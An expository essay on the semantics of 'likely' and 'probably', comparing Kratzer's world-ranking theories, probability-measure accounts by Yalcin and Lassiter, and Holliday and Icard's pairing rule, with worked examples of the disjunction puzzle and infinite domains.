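# What "likely" and "probably" mean, and how they compare with numerical probabilities

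## What is in dispute about the meaning of "likely"?

"A catastrophe is likely" and "There is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe" both express a view about how probable an event is. The percentage can be compared directly with other numbers, but linguists and philosophers disagree about what "likely" contributes that could be compared with a number. English speakers easily mix the two forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow among everyday claims, along with the remark that the Democrats will probably win the next election.

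The philosopher Charles Hamblin raised the modern form of the problem in *The modal "probably"* (1959). He granted that the mathematical theory of probability was well established and scientifically important, but asked whether people who say "It's probably going to rain" are "even vaguely, using the metrical probability concept", where "metrical" means measured in numbers. He thought they were not. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard, 2013) reports that until recently most people in the field agreed with him. The linguist Angelika Kratzer also agreed. In her view, knowing what the words mean does not supply the precise quantities that mathematicians and scientists work with. *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* (Marushak, 2020) describes a "striking shift" since then towards theories that build mathematical probability into the meaning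 of the words.

The dispute is about what a speaker already knows by knowing the word "likely". Everyone in the debate accepts that numerical probabilities are useful and that people can learn to give them.

### Worlds, propositions and entailment

Suppose someone rolls a die and hides it under a cup. As far as the onlookers know, it could show any of its six faces. Semanticists, who study meaning, call each complete way things might be, given the information in play, a *possible world*, and this example needs only six. A *proposition* is what someone says with a sentence, and semanticists usually model it as the set of worlds in which it is true. "The number is even" therefore corresponds to the worlds where the die shows two, four or six. "The number is four" *entails* "the number is even", because the world where the die shows four is one of those three.

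The die has already landed, so the uncertainty here lies in what people know about it. Swanson's *Probability in Philosophy of Language* makes a similar point with a fair raffle. A speaker who knows only that Bob bought four of the hundred tickets can sensibly talk about the chance that Bob won, even though Bob either won or he didn't. Swanson is interested in a further question, whether such talk describes the world at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* surveys competing answers to a separate question, whose information the words refer to (the speaker's, the audience's or that of some wider community).

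Most of the evidence about "likely" consists of judgements about entailment. Competent speakers accept that if rain and high winds together are likely, then rain is likely, so a theory that allowed the premise to be true and the conclusion false would be flawed. A theory would be equally flawed if it validated the inference from "rain is possible" to "rain is likely", which nobody accepts.

Theorists on all sides have to explain some judgements about what is likely as errors in reasoning, and it is not always obvious which ones. If every judgement counted as evidence about meaning, there would be no logic of "likely" left to study. Holliday and Icard recall the experiments in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found people ranking "A and B" as more likely than A alone. No probability measure permits that, and neither does any ranking a semanticist would want to defend. Tversky had earlier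 found people whose comparisons were not transitive. They ranked one option above a second and the second above a third, but not the first above the third.

### Heights, degrees and thresholds

"Likely" behaves in many ways like "tall". People can be very tall or taller than their neighbours, and rain can be very likely or more likely than snow. Linguists call such adjectives *gradable*. *Measurement scales in natural language* (Solt, 2014) sets out a common analysis, in which a gradable adjective relates things to *degrees* on a scale. A scale consists of a set of degrees, an order on them and the dimension they measure, such as height.

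In the *comparative*, "Anna is taller than Zoe", the speaker compares two degrees of height, and the sentence can be true when both women are short. "Anna is tall" is in the *positive form*, with no "more", "very" or number, so something else has to settle how much height is enough. Many linguists suppose that the positive form contains a silent element, usually written "pos", which brings in a *threshold* from the context. A woman of 178 centimetres may pass the threshold in an office and miss it on a basketball team. Brasoveanu and Rett (2017) describe a long debate over the contrast between constructions with "tall" that entail that the person counts as tall and those that do not.

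The same analysis applies to "likely", with propositions in place of people. "Rain is more likely than snow" compares the degrees of likelihood of two propositions, and "Rain is likely" is true if the likelihood of rain reaches the threshold. How high that threshold is and what changes it are difficult questions, but the form of the account doesn't depend on the answers.

Someone can accept this account without accepting numerical probability, because degrees need not be numbers. Solt reports an influential proposal by the philosopher Max Cresswell, who built degrees out of comparisons. On this proposal, Anna's degree of height is the group of everyone exactly as tall as she is. Putting all such groups in order gives a scale of height without any numerical measurement. One can group and order propositions by how likely they are in the same way, provided that any two can be compared. So the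 fact that "likely" is gradable leaves Hamblin's question open.

### What a ranking leaves out

Scales differ in how much information they carry. In Solt's examples, "The Empire State Building is taller than the Washington Monument" needs only an *ordinal scale*, which puts degrees in order. "695 feet taller" needs an *interval scale*, on which the distances between degrees are also meaningful. "Twice as tall" needs a *ratio scale*, which also has a non-arbitrary zero point.

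Turning an order of heights into a ratio scale requires something that corresponds to addition. Solt illustrates this with one person standing on top of another, where the height of the stack is the sum of their heights. For probability, the equivalent of stacking is joining two incompatible propositions with "or". A *probability measure* gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the whole set of worlds. It obeys *finite additivity*, which means that when A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6, so an even number gets 1/2. Not every gradable adjective works like this. Lassiter's *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* (2014) puts comparisons of likelihood in the same class as "heavy" but puts "hot" in a different one. Two parcels weigh more together than either does alone, but two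 cups of warm water poured together are no hotter than the warmer cup.

A *likelihood ordering* ranks propositions by "at least as likely as" and attaches no numbers to them. The following invented forecast shows how much this can leave open. Tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, and only one of the three. Two forecasters, Ana and Boris, give these probabilities:

| Proposition, from most to least likely | Ana | Boris |
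|---|---:|---:|
| Dry or rainy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dry or snowy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Dry | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Rainy or snowy | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Rainy | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Snowy | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both columns obey finite additivity and put the six propositions in the same order, so Ana and Boris will never disagree over a sentence of the form "this is more likely than that". They will disagree about how much more likely rain is than snow (three times as likely for Ana, 1.25 times for Boris), and only Boris will say that there is a 20 percent chance of snow. Someone who knows only the order of the rows cannot choose between the two columns.

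Some rankings are compatible with only one finitely additive measure. If all six faces of a die are equally likely, for example, each face must have probability 1/6. But the ranking determines these numbers only if we assume finite additivity, and it is disputed whether that is part of the meaning of "likely".

### The competing accounts

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter interpret the words with probability measures. Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007) extends a theory of words such as "might" and "must" to cover probability talk. Lassiter's *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* (2010) places "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale with a bottom and a top, and identifies that scale with ordinary numerical probability. On this approach, A is at least as likely as B when the measure gives A a number at least as high. Supporters point to sentences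 that contain percentages, and to inferences without numbers, which they think the older theories get wrong. Supporters needn't assume that a speaker has one exact measure. Marushak describes a version with a set of measures, on which a comparison is true only if every measure in the set agrees. If the set consisted of Ana's column and Boris's column, dry weather would be more likely than rain, but how many times more likely would be unsettled.

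Kratzer's account uses rankings of worlds. The context supplies propositions about the normal course of events, such as that the trains run and the water pipes hold. One world ranks at least as high as another if every one of these propositions that is true in the second is also true in the first. A world with running trains and sound pipes outranks a world in which the pipes burst. A world with burst pipes and a world with stopped trains may not be comparable. A further rule turns this ranking of worlds into a ranking of propositions without using numbers, a step that Holliday and Icard call *lifting*. The lifting rule that Kratzer used in 1991 has consequences that speakers reject, and those failures did much to make probability measures popular. Marushak records that Kratzer herself left a quantitative treatment open in a 1986 paper.

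Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard found that a ranking with a more carefully chosen lifting rule yields almost the same inferences as a probability measure, at least under certain conditions on the ranking. Marushak objects to one of those conditions, which causes problems when there are infinitely many possibilities, and concludes that the probabilistic account still explains the inferences better.

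Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood take an intermediate position in *Confidence Reports*. They propose that "It's likely to rain" requires no probability function, and that one is needed only when other words in the sentence require it, as in "85% likely" or "three times more likely". If they are right, Hamblin's answer was correct for his own example but does not extend to sentences with those added words. Their proposal seems attractive, though it gives up the simplicity of using one numerical scale for every use of "likely".

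### What the accounts do not claim

On the numerical view, someone who calls a catastrophe likely claims that its probability is at or above some threshold. No party to the dispute holds that "likely" by itself stands for a particular probability, such as 0.7. Similarly, "Anna is tall" doesn't give Anna's height, although height is measured in centimetres. If the threshold is 0.5, someone who calls the catastrophe likely and someone who puts its probability at 20 percent cannot both be right, but they could be if some context lowered the threshold to 0.15.

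The two opening sentences can be compared on the ranking view too. Holliday and Icard define "probably" in their formal language as "more likely than not". If "likely" means the same, then calling a catastrophe likely ranks "catastrophe" above "no catastrophe". But anyone who gives a catastrophe 20 percent gives 80 percent to its not happening, and a ranking that fits those figures puts "no catastrophe" above "catastrophe". The word and the number then conflict, even though the meaning of the word contains no number. The two views disagree about how that conflict comes about.

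Holliday and Icard tentatively conclude that intuitions about what follows from what cannot justify building full finite additivity into the meaning of "likely" and "probably", as opposed to a weaker property that a ranking can also have. This does not prove that the ranking view is correct. They decline to say which semantics one should adopt, and they leave open whether their own lifting rule is of any use to linguists. Their conclusion concerns only one kind of evidence, so a probability measure might still be the right model on other grounds.

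Holliday and Icard support the caution with a comparison to time. One can model the moments of time with the rational numbers or with the real numbers, which fill the gaps that the rationals leave. Sentences that use only past and future tense can express the difference, yet Holliday and Icard know of no one who thinks that the English future tense includes a commitment to the real numbers. The best scientific theory of a subject can differ from the meaning of everyday words about it, and they suspect that the same may be true of probability.

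Holliday and Icard suggest that better evidence might come from grammar. Linguists learn about scales from the modifiers that an adjective accepts. For example, a road can be completely flat but a man cannot be completely tall, which suggests that flatness has a maximum and height does not. Holliday and Icard ask whether a similar test could reveal finite additivity, but leave the question open.

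## Why did semanticists bring probability into the meaning of "likely"?

Many semanticists moved from Kratzer's ranking of worlds to probability measures mainly because the ranking mishandles "or", even in sentences that contain no numbers.

### Kratzer's ranking of worlds

In *Modality* (1991), Kratzer proposes that context supplies two sets of propositions. The *modal base* contains the relevant known facts, and the worlds compatible with those facts count as possible. The *ordering source* contains propositions about how things normally go and ranks those worlds from more to less normal.

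The earlier example of the trains and the water pipes has four kinds of world. The one where nothing goes wrong ranks highest, the one where the trains stop and the pipes burst ranks lowest, and the two with a single fault are not comparable. According to the documentation of Linglib, a software library of formal theories of language, Kratzer's ranking doesn't simply count normal features. Suppose the post normally arrives too. A world where only the pipes fail still doesn't outrank a world where the trains and the post both fail, even though less has gone wrong in the first.

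Her lifting rule, which turns this ranking of worlds into a ranking of propositions, is one that the philosopher David Lewis had devised in 1973 for comparing how possible things are:

*A is at least as likely as B if, for every world where B is true, there is a world where A is true that ranks at least as high.*

Related expressions can be defined using "at least as likely as". A is *more* likely than B if A is at least as likely as B but B is not at least as likely as A. A is probable if it is more likely than not-A.

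The rule gives sensible results for the trains. They run in the world where nothing goes wrong, and that world ranks above every world where they stop. By the rule, then, "the trains run" is more likely than "the trains stop", so the trains will probably run. The rule does not rank "the trains stop" against "the pipes burst", which seems right for someone who has no idea which is rarer.

### The disjunction puzzle

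Suppose we toss a fair coin, ignoring the chance that it lands on its edge. The normal course of events favours neither side, so the heads-world and the tails-world rank equally high. The rule correctly implies that heads is at least as likely as heads, and that heads is at least as likely as tails.

But the rule also makes heads at least as likely as "heads or tails", even though the coin may not land heads and "heads or tails" is certain. The disjunction is true in both worlds, so the rule requires a match for each among the worlds where the coin lands heads. The heads-world can match itself, and it can also match the tails-world, which ranks no higher. Marushak credits this example to Yalcin. Lassiter (2015) named the problem in *Epistemic Comparison, Models of Uncertainty, and the Disjunction Puzzle*.

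To prove the general case, suppose every B-world has a match among the A-worlds, and every C-world does too. Any world where "B or C" is true is a B-world or a C-world, so it also has a match. Hence A is at least as likely as "B or C".

In a fair raffle with a hundred tickets, ticket 1 is at least as likely to win as each of the others. Applied repeatedly, Lewis's rule then implies that ticket 1 is at least as likely to win as the other ninety-nine put together. The rule also makes some true sentences false. If someone rolls a fair die, the result will probably not be a six. But the world where the die shows six ranks as high as each of the other five, so the rule makes "six" at least as likely as "not six". This means "not six" is no more likely than "six", and so is not probable.

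The problem also arises when no worlds are tied. Suppose a forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 0.40, rain 0.35 and snow 0.25. If the three worlds are ranked in the same order, Lewis's rule makes dry weather more likely than "rain or snow", because the dry world ranks above both of the others. But the forecaster's probability for "rain or snow" is 0.60, against 0.40 for dry weather.

In all these cases the rule fails because one highly ranked world can match any number of others. Holliday and Icard likewise explain that a single sufficiently normal way for A to happen is enough, however many ways B could happen.

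### Yalcin's tests

By 2010 Yalcin had turned observations like these into a checklist, with twelve patterns of inference that a good theory should validate and three that it should not. Holliday and Icard add a thirteenth good pattern, which Lassiter suggested to them, and work out how Lewis's rule does on the whole list. Some of the patterns are so obvious that only a theorist would bother to write them down (nothing is less likely than a contradiction, for instance, and whatever is probable is possible). These are the more informative ones:

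| Inference | Should it be valid? | Is it valid on Lewis's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A is probable, so not-A is not probable | Yes | Yes |
| "A and B" is probable, so A is probable and B is probable | Yes | Yes |
| A is probable, so "A or B" is probable | Yes | Yes |
| A is at least as likely as B, and B is probable, so A is probable | Yes | No |
| "A but not B" has some likelihood, so "A or B" is more likely than B | Yes | No |
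| A is at least as likely as B, and as C, so A is at least as likely as "B or C" | No | Yes |
| A is at least as likely as not-A, so A is at least as likely as anything | No | Yes |
| A is probable, so A is at least as likely as anything | No | Yes |

Lewis's rule secures eleven of the thirteen good patterns, but it also validates all three bad ones.

Because of the disjunction puzzle, Lewis's rule wrongly implies that if a coin is as likely to land heads as tails, then heads is at least as likely as the sun's rising tomorrow. If A is at least as likely as not-A, then, since A is also at least as likely as itself, the rule makes A at least as likely as "A or not-A". Nothing can be likelier than that proposition, which is true in every world, so A is at least as likely as anything else, including the sunrise. The same reasoning applies to anything probable, such as rain when it will probably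 rain, because whatever is probable is at least as likely as its negation.

The two missing good patterns fail for a related reason. If the coin can also land on its edge, in a world that ranks below both heads and tails, then "heads or tails" is probable. Under Lewis's rule, heads is still at least as likely as "heads or tails". Anything at least as likely as something probable should itself be probable. For example, if rain is at least as likely as high winds, and high winds are likely, then rain is likely. Heads should therefore be probable, but under the rule it is not, because the tails-world ranks as high as the heads-world. The verdict on heads is correct, but the theory reaches it only by giving up an inference that nobody doubts.

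The coin also shows why the pattern that Lassiter suggested fails under Lewis's rule. Tails has some likelihood, so "heads or tails" should be more likely than heads alone, but the rule makes them equally likely.

A theorem of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which Holliday and Icard adapt, suggests that a defender of Lewis's rule can't simply fix some detail and keep the rest. Halpern found a short list of principles from which one can derive every inference about "at least as likely as" that the rule validates, and the bad inference about "B or C" is one of those principles. A defender also can't easily blame the bad predictions on careless reasoners, as theorists do when people judge "A and B" more likely than A. People easily see that heads is less likely than "heads or tails", and thinking harder does not change their minds.

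### Kratzer's revised rule

In a note on her 1991 article, Kratzer says that a later version has superseded it and asks readers to use that version instead. The revision, Kratzer (2012), in *The Notional Category of Modality*, contains a different lifting rule. It first sets aside the worlds where A and B are both true, and then compares what remains:

*A is at least as likely as B unless some world where only B is true ranks above every world where only A is true.*

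This deals with the original coin example. The rule removes the heads-world because heads and "heads or tails" share it. That leaves the tails-world for the disjunction and no worlds for heads. The tails-world therefore trivially ranks above every remaining heads-world, because there are none. So heads is not at least as likely as "heads or tails".

Removing the shared worlds helps in other cases too. Pinter (2010), in *Graded Modality Comparison*, had complained that Kratzer's 1981 definitions could not compare two very probable propositions. Lewis's rule has a similar weakness. It makes "the trains run" and "the trains run and the pipes hold" equally likely, because the most normal world belongs to both. The revised rule correctly makes "the trains run" more likely.

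Lassiter replied that the puzzle returns whenever the propositions do not overlap. When a fair die is rolled, for example, no world belongs to both "one" and "two or three", so there is nothing to set aside. The worlds where the die shows one, two and three rank equally, so the revised rule makes "one" at least as likely as "two or three". It even makes "one" at least as likely as "not one", and it still makes a single raffle ticket as likely to win as the other ninety-nine combined.

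This reply seems decisive, but only against the revised rule. Holliday and Icard quote Kratzer as saying that it is still an open question which notion of comparative possibility best matches ordinary talk of probability, and they repair the lifting in another way.

### Measuring propositions

Yalcin and Lassiter drew a different lesson. If matching worlds one by one gives the wrong results, a theory could instead measure how much probability each proposition has. Their clause for the comparative is:

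*"A is at least as likely as B" is true when P(A) ≥ P(B),*

where P is a finitely additive probability measure on the worlds compatible with the information.

Yalcin had shown in 2007 how to fit such a measure into a theory of "might" and "must". He noticed that "Suppose it isn't snowing and it's likely that it's snowing" sounds incoherent, and so does the same instruction with "it might be snowing". He had already explained the "might" case by treating "It might be snowing" as a condition on a body of information, which holds if the information doesn't rule out snow. A set of worlds is enough to represent the information for "might", but for "probably" he proposed using a probability space instead.

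To build the space, we first divide the worlds into cells according to the questions that the information addresses. For the die under the cup, there are six cells, one for each face. We then count some of the cells as live possibilities and give each live cell a number from 0 to 1, so that the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers of its live cells, and Yalcin calls a proposition probable when that sum is greater than ½.

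Yalcin's account doesn't require people to have a probability for every proposition they can understand. If the cells distinguish only the faces of the die, the measure assigns no probability to "the die is made of bone". Yalcin also marks the live possibilities separately, rather than defining them as those with a probability above zero. When the range of outcomes is continuous, an outcome with probability zero can still happen. For example, a dart can land on an exact point of a board, though the probability of its landing on that point is zero.

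It is easy to see how the measure blocks the three bad inferences:

- Heads has probability ½, and so does tails, but "heads or tails" has probability ½ + ½ = 1. Heads is at least as likely as each of the two and less likely than both together.
- Heads is at least as likely as not-heads, yet plenty of propositions have a probability above ½.
- If rain has probability 0.6 it is probable, and a proposition with probability 0.9 is still more likely.

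The good inferences follow from additivity. Since A and not-A cannot both be true, and one of them must be, P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. A is therefore more likely than not exactly when P(A) > ½, so A and not-A cannot both be probable. The inference that Lewis's rule did not validate also holds. If B is probable, then P(B) > ½, and if A is at least as likely as B, then P(A) ≥ P(B), so P(A) > ½ as well.

For "and", split A into two parts that cannot both be true, "A and B" and "A but not B":

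P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A but not B).

The second term is never negative, so A is at least as probable as "A and B". If the conjunction is above ½, so is A. A similar split handles the pattern that Lassiter suggested:

P(A or B) = P(B) + P(A but not B).

If "A but not B" has any probability at all, then "A or B" must have more than B has.

Probability solves the disjunction puzzle because it is additive, and assigning numbers without additivity would not have been enough. Hamblin's own semantics used what logicians now call possibility measures, which also assign numbers but give "A or B" the larger of the two numbers rather than their sum. If heads and tails both have the value 1, so does "heads or tails", and the puzzle returns.

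Holliday and Icard confirm that finitely additive measures validate all thirteen good inference patterns and none of the three bad ones. This strongly favours the probabilistic clause over either of Kratzer's lifting rules, but it does not show that only additivity could produce the right inferences.

### Propositions that cannot be compared

If a single probability measure assigns numbers to two propositions, either one is more likely than the other or they are equally likely. This is plausible for the outcomes of a raffle, but less so when someone is asked to compare the likelihood of a war in one country with that of a drought in another. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be compared, and Holliday and Icard list him among several careful students of probability who held this view.

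The remedy that Lassiter suggested in 2011 is the set of measures mentioned earlier, in which every measure must agree before a comparison is true. Suppose the set contains Ana's forecast from the earlier example (dry 0.60, rain 0.30, snow 0.10) and a new one by Carla:

| Outcome | Ana | Carla |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dry | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Rainy | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Snowy | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Dry weather is more likely than rain and more likely than snow, because both measures give it a higher probability than either. Carla's measure gives snow a higher probability than rain and Ana's does the reverse, so neither is at least as likely as the other. Denying that rain is at least as likely as snow therefore no longer commits anyone to saying that snow is more likely.

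This change keeps the good inferences. If A has at least as high a number as B in every measure, and B is probable, then A is probable too. But "probable" gets a slightly odd meaning. If A is probable when it is more likely than not-A, the definitions require A's number to be at least ½ in every measure and above ½ in at least one. Rain would then be probable in a set of two measures that give it exactly 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who finds that too generous could require a number above ½ in every measure, but would then need to define "probable" separately from "more likely than".

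If the probabilistic account uses a set of probability measures, it can leave some propositions unranked when the available information doesn't settle which probabilities to use. Kratzer's account left some propositions unranked from the start. The disjunction puzzle does not return, because each measure in the set is still additive.

### "Better", "ought" and a shared core

Kratzer's theory gives "must" a single meaning across its different uses, an advantage that its critics have found hard to match. "John must be home" can report an inference (his lights are on) or an obligation (he has a curfew). In both cases it means that John is home in all the best live worlds. What counts as "best" depends on the context, which supplies known facts and a standard of normality for the inference, and relevant circumstances and a set of ideals or goals for the obligation.

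In *Modality, expected utility, and hypothesis testing*, Chung and Mascarenhas regard this as an essential insight. They point out that most modal expressions across the world's languages have both kinds of reading, which would be a strange coincidence if the two readings had nothing in common.

The theory also uses the same lifting rule for different comparisons. The rule yields "more likely" when worlds are ranked by normality and "better" when they are ranked by how well they meet someone's ideals. The theory therefore predicts that "more likely" and "better" interact with "or" in the same way.

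In *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning*, Lassiter argues that "likely" and "better" do not support the same inferences. Suppose that going to the cinema is at least as good as staying at home, and at least as good as going to the pub. It seems to follow that going to the cinema is at least as good as staying at home or going to the pub. The same inference fails for "likely", so a rule that treats the two words alike here is apparently wrong about one of them.

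Lassiter's explanation is that the words use different measures. For "likely" it is probability, which adds up. For "better" it is *expected value*, the average value of the ways in which a proposition could come true, with the more probable ways counting for more. When B and C cannot both be true, the expected value of "B or C" is a weighted average of their separate values:

EV(B or C) = [P(B) × EV(B) + P(C) × EV(C)] / [P(B) + P(C)].

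If the cinema is worth 8, staying at home 6 and the pub 4, and home and the pub are equally probable, then "home or the pub" is worth 5, the average of 6 and 4. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so anything at least as good as both options, as the cinema is here, is at least as good as their disjunction.

Under expected value, the inference can fail if B and C can both be true. Suppose a host may have two guests, Paul and Rosa, who are delightful separately but quarrel when together. The three possible outcomes are equally probable: Paul comes alone (worth 10), Rosa comes alone (worth 10), or both come (worth 0). "Paul comes" then has an expected value of 5, as does "Rosa comes". But "Paul or Rosa comes" covers all three outcomes, so its expected value is about 6.7. An alternative worth 6 is therefore better than "Paul comes" and better than "Rosa comes", but worse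 than "Paul or Rosa comes". Marushak is right to say only that the inference is "arguably valid" for comparisons of this kind.

Lassiter extends the division to "ought" and "must". As Chung and Mascarenhas describe his theory, "ought" requires a probability above a threshold in "The parcel ought to be here by now", and an expected utility (expected value in terms of desirability) well above a threshold in "You ought to apologise". The theory fits the comparisons better than Kratzer's does, but unlike Kratzer's, it doesn't explain why one word has both readings. Chung and Mascarenhas object that no single mechanism produces both measures, and that expected utility is the more complicated notion because calculating it requires probabilities.

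Repairing the lifting rule for "likely" leaves a defender of Kratzer with a version of the same problem. Marushak observes that if the inference is valid for "better", a rule that blocks it for "likely" cannot work for both words. Context would then have to select the lifting rule as well as the facts and the ordering source, and the two words would share less of their meaning.

Chung and Mascarenhas try to recover the core while keeping probability. On their theory, "must A" is true if A is the only one of the relevant alternatives with a good enough expected value. When "must" expresses an obligation, expected value is expected utility. When it expresses an inference, they use what they call *explanatory value*, which depends on how probable the known facts would be if A were true. Someone comes in with wet hair, and an onlooker says "It must be raining". With wet hair as the only relevant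 fact, the sentence is true if P(wet hair | rain) is high enough and the corresponding figure is too low for every alternative. (The bar means "given".)

Part of their evidence comes from Korean, which typically expresses "John must be home" with a sentence that literally means "Only if John is home, it suffices". That sentence contains both parts of the theory, a condition and an evaluation of what follows from it. The theory also offers an explanation for a famous error. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former student activist, and around 85 percent of their participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The description of Linda is more probable given the longer hypothesis than given the shorter one, so Chung and Mascarenhas predict that people will also be inclined to accept the longer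 hypothesis with "must".

This may be a good theory of "must", but explanatory value would be the wrong measure for "more likely". Wet hair is more probable given rain and no umbrella than given rain alone, so ranking by explanatory value would make "rain and no umbrella" more likely than rain. But rain can't be less likely than rain without an umbrella. The argument from shared meanings is also weaker for "likely" than for "must" or "ought", because "likely" has no second reading that expresses obligation, so a theory can give it an additive measure of its own without giving one word two unrelated meanings.

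## Can a ranking without numbers explain the same inferences?

Probability measures pass Yalcin's tests because they are additive. Lewis's rule fails them because it lets one highly ranked world match any number of others, but a different rule can forbid that without using numbers. Yalcin asked whether there was a better way to get from a ranking of worlds to a ranking of propositions, and Holliday and Icard proposed one.

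### Pairing worlds one to one

Their rule makes a small change to Lewis's:

*A is at least as likely as B if we can pair each world where B is true with its own world where A is true, and that A-world ranks at least as high.*

"Its own" means that no two B-worlds share a partner. A world where A and B are both true can be its own partner.

For a fair coin, "heads or tails" is true in two worlds and "heads" in only one. Those two worlds can't each be paired with a different "heads" world, so "heads" is not at least as likely as "heads or tails". In the raffle, the world where ticket 1 wins can be paired with only one of the ninety-nine worlds where another ticket wins. When there are finitely many worlds and they all rank equally, the rule amounts to counting them.

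Suppose there are four worlds, ranked from highest to lowest as *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The proposition true only in *a* and *b*, written {a,b}, is at least as likely as {b,c}, because we can pair *b* with the higher-ranked *a*, and *c* with the higher-ranked *b*. The reverse fails because no world in {b,c} ranks as high as *a*. Lewis's rule gives the same result.

The rules disagree about {a} and {b,c}. Under Lewis's rule {a} is more likely, because *a* outranks both *b* and *c*. Under the new rule *a* can partner *b* or *c* but not both, and neither of them ranks high enough to partner *a*, so the two propositions are not comparable. Holliday and Icard think this is the right result. If the four worlds have probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, then {a} is more likely than {b,c}, by 0.70 to 0.25. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.15, then {b,c} is more likely, by 0.55 to 0.30.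 Both sets of numbers fit the order of the worlds, so the order alone doesn't justify the conclusion from Lewis's rule that {a} is more likely.

The new rule prevents that mistake. Suppose a ranking of worlds agrees with some probability measure. If the rule makes A at least as likely as B, then the measure gives A at least as much probability as B, because the A-world in each pair is at least as probable as the B-world.

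With finitely many worlds, the pairing rule validates all thirteen good patterns on Yalcin's extended list and none of the three bad ones. The good patterns include the inference from "rain is at least as likely as high winds" and "high winds are likely" to "rain is likely", which Lewis's rule does not validate.

Suppose A is at least as likely as B, so that each world in B has its own partner in A, ranked at least as high. Then not-B is at least as likely as not-A, because we can also find a partner outside B for each world outside A. A world outside both A and B can partner itself. A world outside A but in B already has a partner in A. If that partner is also in B, it has a partner in turn, and we follow the chain until it reaches a world outside B. With finitely many worlds, the chain must reach one, because no two worlds share a partner and so the chain never revisits a world. The world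 it reaches can partner the one we started from, since no step leads to a lower-ranked world. Now suppose B is more likely than not-B. A is at least as likely as B, and not-B is at least as likely as not-A, so A is more likely than not-A and is therefore probable.

### The same logic as a set of measures

A rule that handles all sixteen patterns correctly could still fail on others. *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, 2021), a corrected version of a 2017 conference paper, proves a general result for finitely many worlds. The pairing rule validates exactly the same inferences about "at least as likely as" as the semantics that uses sets of probability measures.

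Part of the proof is a method for replacing measures with rankings. The forecaster from the last section gives dry weather 0.40, rain 0.35 and snow 0.25. If we rank three worlds in that order, the pairing rule can't compare dry weather with "rain or snow", although she judges "rain or snow" more likely. But we can replace the three worlds with twenty that all rank equally, eight of them dry, seven rainy and five snowy. "Rain or snow" then has twelve worlds and dry weather has eight, so "rain or snow" is more likely under the pairing rule.

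For a set of measures, we build a separate block of worlds for each measure. Ana's forecast (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) needs six dry worlds, three rainy and one snowy. Carla's (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) needs eleven, four and five. Worlds within a block rank equally, and worlds in different blocks are not comparable, so we pair worlds only within a block. Dry weather is more likely than rain because it has more worlds in both blocks. Rain and snow are not comparable, because there are more rainy worlds than snowy ones in Ana's block and fewer in Carla's. These are the same results that the set of measures gave.

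The pairing rule differs from a semantics with a single measure only in allowing propositions that cannot be compared, which many people regard as an advantage. A sceptic might object that the twenty worlds still encode probabilities, since the number of copies has simply replaced the number 0.40. This objection is reasonable if the recipe is meant to describe what speakers have in mind. Kratzer's ordering source was supposed to come from propositions about the normal course of events, and it is hard to see why those would produce exactly eight dry worlds. But the objection does not affect the theorem, which concerns only which inferences are valid. If two theories validate the same inferences, no judgement about those inferences can support one theory over the other.

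Marushak says that many people drew this moral from the work on pairing, and he lists Lassiter's 2015 paper as one example. That paper also criticises the pairing semantics on separate grounds, and there are further doubts about whether the rule suits other uses of probability words. Marushak himself objects that the moral is wrong even for the inferences.

### An unknown number of stars

The argument about rain and high winds depended on the chain of partners ending. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues note that their result about which inferences are valid extends to some infinite cases, provided there is no infinite sequence of different worlds in which each ranks at least as high as the one before. Marushak calls this condition the Noetherian restriction, and his example shows what happens without it.

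Suppose you learn that the number of stars is finite but have no idea how large it is. There is one world for each number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and all the worlds rank equally. We can pair each world with the one that has twice as many stars (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6). Every partner has an even number of stars, and no two worlds share a partner. By the pairing rule, "the number of stars is even" is at least as likely as "there is some number of stars", which is certain.

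An even number of stars should then be likely. But we can also pair each even number with the next odd one, 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. This makes "odd" at least as likely as "even", so "even" is not more likely than not. The inference from "A is at least as likely as B" and "B is likely" to "A is likely" therefore fails. The chain of partners from the world with one star runs through 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and never reaches a world outside "there is some number of stars".

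The restriction blocks the example by forbidding an infinite set of worlds that all rank equally. Marushak argues that this rules out too much. In Kratzer's theory, worlds rank equally when the context supplies no standard of normality, and it would be strange if this could happen only with finitely many possibilities. It also seems coherent to think that, above some threshold, any number of stars is as likely as any other. Someone might also think that a random process fixed a physical constant and that every value in some range was equally likely.

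Holliday and Icard defend the restriction by pointing out that probability measures face a similar limit. If infinitely many worlds had probabilities above zero that never decreased, the total would exceed 1. Marushak replies that a measure can give every world probability zero. Finite additivity permits this because it applies only to finitely many propositions at a time. Each particular number of stars can therefore have probability zero while "there is some number of stars" has probability 1, but the pairing rule has no equivalent way to avoid the limit.

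He also considers some repairs. One could allow only finitely many worlds, but natural language plausibly requires infinite sets of possibilities. One could compare how densely two sets of numbers are spread (even numbers make up half of any long run), but that arguably reintroduces quantitative probability. Or one could apply the rule only to propositions true in finitely many worlds, but then it could not rank "the number of stars is even" as more likely than something known to be impossible.

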